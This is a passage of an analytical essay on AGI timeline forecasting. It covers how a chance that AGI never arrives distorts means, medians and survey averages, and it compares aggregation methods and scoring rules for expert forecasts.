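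Beliefs other than infeasibility can also make π rise. The *survextrap* paper, which describes software for extending survival curves, points out that a group in which some people can never have the event has the same curve as one in which everybody's hazard falls towards zero. A forecaster who thinks AGI research will get steadily harder could therefore have the same curve as one who doubts that AGI is feasible, and would update in the same way.

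Putter and Andersen think medical researchers should model what happens to patients who never have the event being studied, not just estimate a "cured" share. They reanalysed data on 1,406 leukaemia patients who had bone marrow transplants. A cure model suggested that patients over 30 were slightly more likely never to relapse, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. But these patients were much more likely to die without relapsing, which is a more plausible explanation for the difference than a cure. Forecasters of AGI could similarly split π into the probabilities of infeasibility, catastrophe and a ban, since only some of these rise as uneventful years pass.

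### Do people update correctly?

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, tested people on a problem with the same structure. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put a letter in your desk, where it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. You search the drawers in order and have found nothing so far. Participants had to judge how likely it now was that the letter was in the desk, and how likely it was to be in the next drawer.

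The easiest solution is to treat "somewhere else" as two more drawers that you can't open, which makes ten equally likely places.

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Falk and colleagues call these the long-term and short-term "hope functions". In AGI terms, the long-term hope is 1 − π, and the short-term hope is the chance of arrival in the next period. They move in opposite directions here because fewer and fewer drawers are left to search. The conditional mean number of drawers still to open falls from 4.5 to 1. The same pattern applies to a forecaster who is sure that AGI will arrive by some deadline or never, and who considers every year before the deadline equally likely.

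The other problem concerned a bus that had a 60% chance of still running that night. If it was running, it was equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. The 61 subjects, psychology undergraduates and final-year high-school students, each answered one desk problem and one bus problem. They answered one about long-term hope and the other about short-term hope. For one they gave numbers, and for the other they said only whether the probability had gone up or down.

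Of the subjects, 35 answered that the long-term hope falls and 27 that the short-term hope rises, but only 12 gave both answers. None of the subjects asked for numbers got all three right. About two thirds of the answers treated some probability as fixed. In 43 of the 122 answers, the chance that the letter was in the desk (or that the bus would come) stayed the same however long the search had failed. In another 38, the chance for each drawer or interval stayed the same, so every failure subtracted that amount from the total.

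If ten years pass without AGI in the running example, the chance that it ever arrives should fall from 80% to 33%. A forecaster who made the first error would still say 80%. One who made the second would subtract the 70% chance of arrival in those ten years and say 10%.

Falk and colleagues suspect that some subjects overapplied the lesson that coin tosses are independent. All of them had taken some introductory statistics, and several compared the search to a lottery or to the sex of successive babies. The search is different because each empty drawer is evidence about where the letter is.

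Drawing the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, helped a good deal. A third of 54 new subjects solved that version, and in a further survey of 109 students, 56% of the answers were correct. Yet none of these 163 people went on to solve the bus problem. The researchers attribute the difference to the locked drawers, which make the missing 20% visible and have no counterpart in the bus problem. AGI seems closer to the bus problem, since no date on the calendar corresponds to "never".

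In another version of the problem, the searcher forgets which drawers they have opened and may try the same one again. Both hopes then fall, but more slowly, and after seven failures there is still a 61% chance that the letter is in the desk. If it is there, the average number of further tries needed to find it is always eight. The figures follow the same pattern for the forecaster above who doubts that AGI is feasible.

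*hope function*, a LessWrong post introducing an online transcript of the study, applies the idea to checking each year whether anyone has created AI. According to the post, this undercuts a common way of mocking old technology forecasts. One familiar joke is that AGI is always twenty years away. If the hazard is constant, a forecaster should give the same remaining wait every year, so repeating the estimate isn't a mistake in itself. The repetition is more suspicious if the forecaster also thinks AGI may be infeasible but never raises π.

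A commenter on the post doubted that subjects who answered 50% would really bet on the bus at even odds at 11:59. Another thought that people who had waited that long would realise it probably wasn't coming. That is probably right about buses, because people have waited for them many times, but nobody has comparable experience with AGI. Professional forecasters may well still do better than students solving a puzzle on paper.

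### New evidence can outweigh elapsed time

Time passing without AGI can't by itself lower π or make the median or the conditional mean date earlier. If a forecaster lowers π or moves either date earlier, something else must have changed.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, reported earlier medians than the previous forecast three months before. It forecast when an "Automated Coder" would exist, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. With a constant hazard and no chance of "never", three months without the milestone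 would have moved each median three months later.

Much of the change came from data published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long those tasks take people. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months and revised his estimate to four months. He also cut the task length he considered necessary for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

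According to the AI Futures Project's records, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI shifted later by about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026. Under a constant hazard, the passage of time could explain only about one year of that shift. Kokotajlo attributed the rest partly to colleagues' arguments and partly to progress that was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

Forecasters can check for earlier signs of AGI as well as whether AGI itself has arrived. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant AI completing eight-hour tasks on METR's tests half the time by August. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without the very large jumps those arguments had suggested.

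The figures moved more in November 2026 than in April. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

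Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that people are updating too quickly on this evidence. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research. It doesn't address whether automated research would lead to AI that beats top experts at everything else, which is where many people with long timelines expect the bottleneck. This seems right about what the report measured, and it suggests that such evidence should often change estimates of when AGI will arrive more than the probability that it ever will.

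Suppose that in the running example year two has passed without AGI, and new evidence triples the odds of year five against every other scenario, including "never". π falls from 34% to 21%, the median returns to year five, and the conditional mean date moves from year 12.9 to year 9.1. If the evidence instead triples the odds of year five only against the other dates, π stays at 34% and the median is year ten, but the conditional mean date is still year 9.1.

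## How group averages treat forecasters who answer "never"

Every average so far has been over one forecaster's scenarios, but surveys also average over people. Suppose a survey asks three experts for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. One says 2035, another says 2060, and the third says "never", meaning they think the chance never reaches 50%. People calculating the group's mean often leave out the third answer.

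Leaving out "never" answers is also conditioning, but on people instead of scenarios. The result is the average among forecasters who named a year, so the same beliefs can be included or excluded depending on the question. The forecaster in the running example sees a 60% chance of AGI within five years. If a survey asked for the 50% date, they would answer "five years" and be included in the average. If it asked for the 90% date, they would have to answer "never", because they see only an 80% chance that AGI ever arrives. The average would then exclude them, along with their belief that AGI will probably arrive early.

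### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and two conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Their total of 170 responses counts some people more than once because they belonged to more than one group. They asked when AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming no major negative disruption to science. For each of three probabilities, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

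| Chance that the milestone has arrived | Median year | Mean year | Ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 |

These figures are out of date as forecasts, but how Müller and Bostrom calculated them still matters because their medians and means leave out everyone who ticked "never".

If all 170 answered the 90% question, 142 named a year. Counting the other 28 as infinitely late makes the mean infinite. The median stays finite but moves later. Half of 170 is 85, about 60% of 142, so the new median is the 60th percentile of the years named. (This is the same conversion as for one person's percentiles, with 0.5 / 0.835 in place of 0.5 / 0.8.) Müller and Bostrom didn't publish that percentile, so we know only that it is 2075 or later. For the 50% date, where only seven people ticked "never", the median moves only to the 52nd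 percentile.

The mean also depends on how respondents expressed extreme doubt. One more "never" answer would have left the mean 90% date at 2183, but one more answer of 5000 would have raised it by about 20 years. If all 28 respondents who ticked "never" had picked 5000 instead, the mean would have been 2647.

Ticking "never" for the 90% date implies only that a respondent's π is at least 10%, so the 28 did not necessarily think such AI would never exist. If everyone answered all three questions consistently, the ticks place each respondent's π within a range.

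| Answers | Implied π | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| A year for all three dates | At most 10% | 142 |
| "Never" for the 90% date only | 10% to 50% | 21 |
| "Never" for the 50% and 90% dates | 50% to 90% | 5 |
| "Never" for all three | At least 90% | 2 |

The average π across the group was therefore somewhere between 4% and 18%. The 90% average leaves out 28 forecasters, 21 of whom had named a year by which they gave the milestone a 50% chance.

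Each row of the published results also leaves out a different set of people, so a group's mean date for a 90% chance can be earlier than its mean date for a 50% chance. Suppose one person gives 2030 for a 50% chance and 2040 for a 90% chance, and another gives 2100 and "never". The mean 50% date is 2065, but the mean 90% date is 2040, because it excludes the second person. There was no such reversal in this survey, where the mean rose from 2081 to 2183, but the two means still cover different groups, and the second group contains fewer sceptics.

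Some respondents seem to have used "never" loosely. In an earlier question about which research approaches would contribute most, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30, chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only two people ticked "never" when asked for the year by which the aim had a 10% chance of success, so most of those 30 apparently gave a year, unless they skipped the question.

Müller and Bostrom also published votes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where a blunter question got far more "never" answers. The 123 voters chose when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty (41%) chose "never" and another fifty chose "more than 50 years". Voters couldn't give a probability, so someone with a π of 60% and someone with a π of 100% would probably both have chosen "never". The audience and the milestone were different too, so the 41%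 can't be compared directly with the 4% who ticked "never" for Müller and Bostrom's 50% date.

### Samotsvety's eight forecasters

In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety published individual AGI forecasts from eight of its members, so readers can check who was missing from an average. The group defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human who is in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts.

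| Forecaster | 50% date | 90% date | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2034 | None | 78% |
| F3 | 2039 | 2120 | 87% |
| F4 | 2039 | 2088 | 93% |
| F5 | 2037 | 2075 | 91% |
| F6 | 2035 | None | 80% |
| F7 | 2037 | 2250 | 80% |
| F8 | 2050 | 2200 | 70% |
| F9 | 2060 | 2250 | 67% |
| Published mean | 2041 | 2164 | 81% |

F1 and F6 had no 90% date because they put the chance of AGI ever arriving at 80–90%. The published 2164 is the mean of the other six dates, which add up to 12,983. The means in the other two columns cover all eight people.

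The two missing forecasters, F1 and F6, also have the earliest 50% dates in the group. They answered "never" because of possible catastrophe, not scepticism about the technology. The footnotes cite "non-recoverable catastrophic risks" for F1 and existential risks other than AI misalignment for F6. Müller and Bostrom had told their respondents to assume no such catastrophe would occur, but Samotsvety's forecasters had to allow for one. An average that drops F1 and F6 therefore excludes two people who expected AGI soon unless a catastrophe came first.

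If the missing dates of forecasters who answered "never" count as infinitely late, the mean is infinite and the median 90% date moves from 2160 to 2225. That median differs somewhat from the date by which the group as a whole gives AGI a 90% chance, which requires averaging the eight forecasters' probabilities at each date. Samotsvety did this only for 2030, 2050 and 2100. If straight lines connect the probabilities each person gave, the average for 2164 is roughly 85–90%, depending on how far the curves of F1, F6 and the three forecasters with the shortest timelines rise after their last stated points.

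Samotsvety also gave a 95% interval for the 90% date by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations. The interval runs from 2008 to 2320, so it begins 15 years before the forecasts. The method assumes a roughly symmetrical spread of answers, which AGI forecasts rarely have.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

In their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace and colleagues used a different method, which keeps the "never" answers. They asked 1,714 of the researchers about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined in terms of tasks. About half gave the number of years until it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

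Another 774 answered a similar question about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Only the first question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

The team fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, then averaged the heights of the curves at each year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers' summary, calls the result the "aggregate forecast". The forecast reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

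Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100 million years. In the 2022 edition, they had used the largest number any other respondent gave. They report that their results were insensitive to the 100 million figure. That makes sense because they averaged probabilities, and changing the figure to a billion hardly affects anyone's probability of AGI this century.

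In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) uses the unprocessed answers on high-level machine intelligence to show that averaging the years would not have worked.

| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | Mean answer | Median answer | 85th percentile of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 1,310 years | 20 years | 50 years |
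| 90% | 457,000 years | 50 years | 100 years |

The mean is 1,310 years, although at least 85% of these respondents gave 50 years or less for the 50% date. One or more very large finite answers must have raised it. "Never" can't be the reason, because if about 857 people answered in this form, a single "never" entered as 100 million would have added more than 100,000 years to the mean. One answer of a million years would account for nearly all of the 1,310.

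In the 90% row, by contrast, the mean of 457,000 years is about what four "never" answers would produce. For full automation of labour, the means are 508,000, 784,000 and 1.01 million years, consistent with two, three and four such answers among roughly 387 people. If this reading is right, at most about 1% of respondents answered "never" for any of these dates, compared with 16.5% for Müller and Bostrom's 90% date.

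The two surveys had different respondents and were conducted a decade apart, and AI improved a great deal in between. But the 2023 milestones were more demanding, which should have led to more "never" answers, yet there were fewer. Part of the reason is probably that Müller and Bostrom put a "never" box on the form, while the 2023 respondents had only a text field. People may not think to answer "never" unless the form offers it.

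Respondents who gave probabilities didn't face this problem, since someone who thinks the milestone will never arrive can write 0%. At least 15% of them wrote 0% for full automation of labour within 50 years, and the mean of all the answers to that question could still be calculated, at 24.7%. On high-level machine intelligence, the mean probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years were 18%, 35% and 55%, close to the medians of 10%, 30% and 50%.

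Forecasters who gave probabilities tended to expect later arrival than those who gave dates. Their combined 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away, compared with 17 years for those who gave dates. Grace and colleagues don't know which kind of answer is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

### What the gamma curves do to "never"

The survey team kept the "never" answers, but the curve fitting lost much of the information in them. Suppose a respondent gives 20 years for a 10% chance, 50 years for a 50% chance and "never" for a 90% chance, so π is at least 10%. The team enters the last answer as 100 million years. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't match all three points. The curve through the first two is practically at 100% long before year 100 million, so it misses the third by about ten percentage points. The fitting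 method still chooses this curve, because it minimises the squared gaps in probability and other gamma curves have a larger total. The fit therefore treats even a respondent who answered "never" as certain that AGI will arrive.

Adamczewski found the same pattern in the fits more generally. When a gamma curve couldn't match all three points, it tended to match two and miss either the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through every stated point. This changed the group's forecast very little, partly because most of the original fits were acceptable. That suggests dates such as 2047 don't depend much on the choice of curve, but it is little evidence about π, since three points don't determine the curve beyond the last one.

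### Averaging probabilities and averaging years

Adamczewski calls averaging the probabilities at each year "vertical" and averaging the years at each probability "horizontal", after the directions on a graph of cumulative probability curves. An invented panel of three forecasters shows why the two methods treat "never" so differently. The first is the forecaster from the running example, the second is sure AGI will arrive in either 10 or 30 years, with equal chances, and the third is sure it never will.

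| Probability that AGI has arrived | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 30 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 42% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Sure that AGI arrives | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Sure that it never does | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 14% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Middle value | 0% | 0% | 50% | 80% |

To average the years, we use each person's 50% date. The first person's is year 5, the second's is year 10, and the third has none. Leaving out the third person gives an average of 7.5 years, counting them as infinite gives infinity, and assigning them 100 million years gives about 33 million. None of these is a sensible summary of the panel. Even 7.5 years is misleading, since the average probability of AGI by then is only 20%.

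Averaging the probabilities needs no such decision. A probability can't go below 0% or above 100%, so one member of a panel of three can move the average by at most a third of that range. The sceptic contributes 0% at every date. The averaged curve reaches 50% at year 30 and levels off at 60%, so the panel's π is 40%, the average of the members' 20%, 0% and 100%. The curve gives the probability that AGI would have arrived by each date if we picked a panel member at random and then drew an arrival time from that person's forecast.

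The panel's plain mean is still infinite if even one member has a π above zero, because the panel's π is then above zero too.

Adamczewski prefers the median of the forecasts. One advantage is that the vertical and horizontal versions agree. In the panel, the middle 50% date is year 10, and the middle probability also reaches 50% in year 10. The sceptic counts as one vote for "late", however extreme their view. The drawback is that the panel's π falls to 20%, the middle member's value, and would still be 20% if the sceptic's π were only 30%.

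Using the median curve instead of the average can change the result a good deal. In the survey, as in the panel, the median curve starts below the average curve and later overtakes it, so the date looks less uncertain. Adamczewski rates the numerical effect as high but has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. His caution seems right, because the two methods measure different things about a group that disagrees.

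Respondents are sharply split on full automation of labour. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster gives probabilities near 0% and another gives probabilities near 100%, so an average in the middle describes hardly anyone. The low cluster also holds the averaged curve down for centuries, and under the original method the curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The method always produces such a date because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. If more than 20% of the group's probability were really on "never", the averaged curve would not reach 80% at any date.

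Some forecasters recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, but this method gives about 1%. Samotsvety calculated both and got almost the same results, because none of its eight forecasters gave an extreme probability for the dates in question. The method fails when someone answers 0%, as many of the surveyed researchers did. That person's odds are zero, so one member who is certain of "never" makes the group's result 0%, or undefined if another member answers 100%.

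### Combining conditional means

The averaged curve has a conditional mean too. If person i has a never-probability πᵢ and a conditional mean mᵢ, the group's conditional mean is

(sum of (1 − πᵢ) × mᵢ) / (sum of (1 − πᵢ))

Each person's conditional mean counts in proportion to the chance they give AGI of arriving. The person who is sure of "never" has no conditional mean and a weight of zero. The panel's weighted average is therefore (0.8 × 7.175 + 1 × 20) / 1.8, or 14.3 years. A simple average of the other two members' conditional means is 13.6 years.

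The weights matter more if the sceptic becomes slightly less sceptical. Suppose they now give AGI a 1% chance and expect it in 100 years if it arrives. The simple average of the conditional means jumps from 13.6 years to 42.4, while the weighted average rises only from 14.3 to 14.8. To calculate the weighted average, an analyst needs each person's probability and conditional mean. Separate questions about whether and when AGI will arrive, like those the Forecasting Research Institute put to its panel, can provide both. An analyst can't recover them from medians published separately for each question.

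### Newer surveys

AI Impacts has run the expert survey again since 2023. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, wrote in October 2025 that results from a 2024 edition were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in May 2026. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, treat the 2023 edition as the most recent large survey of experts. The dates forecast in that edition are probably later than experts would give now. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI had progressed faster than experts expected.

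## Which summary suits scoring and decisions

### What each error measure rewards

The summary a forecaster should give depends on the rule used to measure how wrong the forecast was. Suppose a forecaster names one arrival time, x, and later receives a penalty based on the true time, T. Three common penalties are the squared error, (x − T)², the absolute error, |x − T|, and a fixed penalty for any guess that isn't exactly right. The table applies them to the running example, leaving out the "never" scenarios for now.

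| Guess | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Chance of being exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 108.0 | 5.2 | 52.5% |
| 5 years | 86.0 | 5.3 | 22.5% |
| 7.2 years | 81.2 | 6.4 | 0% |

The mean gives the smallest average squared error. As the guess x changes, that average changes at a rate of 2(x − E[T]), which is zero only when x equals the mean. With absolute error, moving the guess slightly later increases the error in scenarios where AGI comes before the guess and reduces it by the same amount in those where AGI comes after. These effects balance when half the probability lies on each side, so the best guess is the median. Under the fixed penalty, the best guess is the mode. Here the median and mode are both two years.

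Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that a well-informed forecaster can score worse than an uninformed one when the summary doesn't match the penalty. He simulated 100,000 one-day-ahead forecasts of a volatile asset's value. One forecaster knew the process that generated the values and always gave the true mean, while another said 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had a lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but a slightly higher average absolute error, 0.97 against 0.96. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and giving it would have cut the informed forecaster's average absolute error to 0.86.

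Gneiting concludes that anyone who requests a forecast should either announce the penalty in advance or name the summary they want. People who ask about AGI timelines rarely do either.

The mode is harder to score. A fixed penalty for wrong guesses works when there are only a few possible dates, but on a continuous time scale almost no guess is exactly right. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, prove that no penalty makes the mode the unique best guess for every continuous distribution with a single peak. The usual substitute is to accept any guess within a margin of the actual date. With a margin of 18 months, the best guess in the running example is 3.5 years, because it is close enough to both year two and year five, even though the forecaster gives AGI no chance of arriving at 3.5 years.

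### What "never" does to the penalties

With the 20% chance of "never" restored, any finite guess has a 20% chance of being infinitely wrong, so its expected squared error and expected absolute error are both infinite. A guess of five years therefore scores the same as a guess of five thousand. Guessing "never" also has infinite expected error, because it is infinitely wrong in the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives.

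For the median, the solution is to measure errors on a different time scale, one that keeps the order of the dates but has an upper limit. One such scale is

g(t) = t / (t + 10)

This puts two years at 0.17, five at 0.33, ten at 0.50, thirty at 0.75 and "never" at 1. The average absolute error on this scale is 0.288 for a guess of two years, 0.262 for five and 0.295 for ten. The best guess is five years, which is also the median. Any other increasing scale with an upper limit gives the same answer, because the median depends only on the order of the outcomes. If π is above 50%, there is no finite median, and a later guess always scores better, so no finite guess is best.

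Gneiting gives a version for other percentiles that penalizes guesses differently depending on whether they are too late or too early. For the 10th percentile, the penalty per unit of error is nine times as large when the guess is too late. His theorem covers finite outcomes and requires the average of g(T) to be finite. If g has an upper limit, this average is finite even when T can be infinite.

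Changing the scale doesn't rescue the mean. With squared error, the best guess is the time whose g equals the average of g(T), which is 8.3 years in the running example. If the 10 in the formula becomes 1, the best guess is 4.5 years, and if it becomes 100, it is 33 years. (A scale that rises steadily and stops at a horizon gives the restricted mean.)

### Scoring a conditional mean

An organiser who wants honest conditional means can charge the squared error only if AGI arrives. The average penalty in the running example is then

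0.8 × E[(x − T)² | T is finite]

which is smallest when x is 7.2 years. Gneiting proves a general result for penalties multiplied by a weight, w(T), that depends on the outcome. With squared error, the best guess becomes E[T × w(T)] / E[w(T)]. A weight of one for arrival and zero for "never" turns this into 5.74 / 0.8, the definition of the conditional mean.

This penalty does not measure the accuracy of π. Someone with a π of 1% and someone with a π of 90% can both minimize their expected penalty by answering 7.2 years, and neither receives a penalty if AGI never arrives.

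Asking for a full distribution and scoring it only if AGI arrives would be worse. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain that weighting a sound scoring rule by the outcome gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. A forecaster's best strategy is to multiply each probability by its weight and rescale. In the running example, the forecaster would report the rescaled probabilities for the four dates and zero for "never".

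Looking back only at striking outcomes has a similar effect. Lerch and colleagues simulated a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster's average squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist looked better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12. They compare this with the credit given to economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08. If people check old AGI timelines only once AGI has arrived, forecasters who gave no weight to "never" will have an unfair advantage.

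One remedy is the censored likelihood score, which also tests the probability of the condition. Here the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, including "never". The forecaster in the running example would receive a penalty of 0.87 if AGI arrived in two years and 1.61 if it never arrived. Someone with the same relative odds who claimed to be certain of arrival would receive a penalty of only 0.64 if AGI arrived in two years, but an infinite penalty if it never arrived.

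Nobody can collect that second payment, though, until someone establishes that AGI will never arrive, and that may be impossible in any finite time. A ban that has held for a century could still lapse, and a catastrophe that ended research for good might leave nobody to calculate the scores.

Having to wait for the outcome is a problem for the conditional mean too. If the organiser closes the contest after 20 years and penalises errors only when AGI has arrived by then, the best answer in the running example is 3.9 years instead of 7.2.

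### Why probabilities for fixed dates are easier to score

People can settle the question "Will AGI arrive within five years?" in five years if they agree on what counts as AGI. The answer is no whether AGI would arrive in 40 years or never, so nobody has to tell those two cases apart.

A standard penalty for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if AGI has arrived and 0 if it hasn't. The forecaster in the running example says 60%, so the penalty is 0.16 if AGI arrives in time and 0.36 if it doesn't. If 60% is the correct probability, the average penalty is 0.24. Leaving out the "never" scenarios and saying 75% would raise it to 0.2625. The penalty can't exceed 1, so its average is always finite. π also affects the score, because a higher chance of "never" lowers the probability of arrival by every date. Like any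 method based on waiting, though, the score can't be used to separate π from the chance of late arrival.

An organiser can score forecasts for several dates by adding up their Brier scores. Lerch and colleagues describe a common measure, the continuous ranked probability score, that does this for every possible threshold. For AGI, this measure needs a final date. Without one, the total penalty in the running example would grow without limit, because the curve stays at 80% forever while the outcome settles at 0 or 1.

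Forecasting sites already handle dates beyond a question's range in much the same way. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, if the answer lies above a question's upper bound, the site scores the forecast like a yes-or-no question, using the total probability the forecaster placed beyond that bound. For the general AI question, this scoring would have to wait until the end of 2199.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts before 2028 is much easier to check. If such AI arrives in time, the penalty will be 0.12 for someone who said 65% and 0.42 for someone who said 35%. A substantial slowdown would complicate the scoring, because the project now forecasts progress at the fastest technically feasible pace.

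However, one result is weak evidence about who forecasts well, since an event with a 35% chance happens about a third of the time. Questions about intermediate progress provide more results. Epoch AI's *how well did forecasters predict 2025 ai progress* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have a long timeline, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards AGI. Good benchmark forecasts therefore don't settle whose AGI timeline is better.

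### Two decisions that the conditional mean gets wrong

Suppose the forecaster in the running example is considering a project that takes four years and is worthless if AGI comes first. The forecaster gives AGI a 42% chance of arriving in year two, so the project has a 42% chance of failing. If it would be worth $1 million when finished, it is worth $580,000 on average before costs. Neither the conditional mean of 7.2 years nor the median of five years shows this risk, because both are longer than the project takes.

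With the same relative odds, the chance of failure would be about 5% if π were 90% and 52% if π were 1%. The conditional mean is 7.2 years in all three cases. This decision depends on the probability of AGI within four years, which no average provides.

Toby Ord does a similar calculation in *broad timelines*. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by about 20%, whereas someone who planned only for the early scenarios might never start writing. Ord adds that AI safety work may be more valuable now because fewer people are doing it, which is a separate reason to prefer faster projects.

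The second decision concerns a benefit received when AGI arrives, such as an investment that pays $1 on that day. With continuous discounting at 5% a year, $1 received in t years is worth e^(−0.05t) today. If AGI never arrives, the investment pays nothing.

| Arrival time | Probability | Value today of $1 paid then | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 42% | $0.905 | $0.380 |
| 5 years | 18% | $0.779 | $0.140 |
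| 10 years | 10% | $0.607 | $0.061 |
| 30 years | 10% | $0.223 | $0.022 |
| Never | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | 100% | | $0.603 |

To find the certain arrival time with the same value, set e^(−0.05t) equal to 0.603:

t = −ln(0.603) / 0.05 = 10.1 years

The forecast is therefore worth the same as certain arrival in about 10.1 years, or 10.2 with annual compounding. Of the 10.1 years, 5.6 come from the distribution of arrival dates if AGI arrives, and 4.5, or −ln(0.8) / 0.05, come from the chance that it never does.

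Treating the conditional mean as a certain date values the payment at $0.70, which is too high because it ignores the chance that AGI never arrives. Multiplying by the 80% chance of arrival gives $0.56, which is too low because the 30-year scenario adds a lot to the average wait but can't reduce the payment's value below zero.

Discounting works like the scales with an upper limit described above, except that the scale now comes from the decision. The equivalent date still depends on the discount rate, and is 17.6 years at 2% and 7.0 years at 10%. But unlike the conditional mean, it hardly depends on whether AGI arrives extremely late or never. If the last 10% of the probability moves from year 30 to year 10,000, the equivalent date is 10.9 years, and it is the same if that probability moves to "never".

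### When the conditional mean is the right input

The conditional mean is right for a cost that arises only if AGI arrives and that grows in proportion to the wait. Suppose a museum plans to commission a history of the years leading up to AGI, at $100,000 for each year covered. If AGI never arrives, the museum pays nothing. If AGI does arrive, the expected cost is 7.175 × $100,000, or $717,500. Multiplying that by 0.8, the probability that AGI arrives, gives an overall expected cost of $574,000.

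The conditional mean's sensitivity to late dates is appropriate here, because a longer history would cost more to produce. If the last 10% of the probability moved from year 30 to year 100, the expected cost given arrival would rise to about $1.6 million. But an average may not be enough for a museum with little money in reserve. Under the original forecast, the museum has a one-in-eight chance of a $3 million bill if AGI arrives.

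A company that pays staff to monitor AI research until AGI arrives also has to pay them if AGI never comes. If it would end the programme after 50 years regardless, it should budget for the restricted mean of 15.7 years.

### One number or several

These decisions need different summaries of the same beliefs, which is a good reason to publish the whole distribution, or at least several percentiles and π. Gneiting also thinks forecasts should ideally be distributions. Ord argues that a single date is bad for planning as well as communication. A planner who treats the most likely presidential term as settled doesn't prepare for AGI arriving sooner, and misses projects that are worthwhile only if it arrives later. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from three to a hundred years.

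Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, "not point estimates to optimize around". They add that even a well-founded probability may not help much, because an official can't infer from an event's 20% chance whether a particular policy would change that chance. They therefore want forecasters to estimate how timelines would vary with policy.

The case for one number is mostly practical. Gneiting accepts that people need single figures for reports, markets and decisions, and they are much easier to remember and repeat. One commenter on Ord's essay said that most of their friends would struggle with a distribution, and that three percentiles would confuse them even more than two. Ord replied that he didn't know the best way to communicate timelines, but suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will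 probably come before 2040.

Readers still pick out one figure when forecasters publish more detail, and they may pick the wrong one. The AI Futures Project put its forecasting model online with a default forecast based on Eli Lifland's settings. According to the project, four newspapers presented this forecast as Daniel Kokotajlo's view, although the page included a note on whose settings were used. The project then changed the default to Kokotajlo's. This suggests that forecasters should choose a headline figure themselves, even when they also publish the full distribution.

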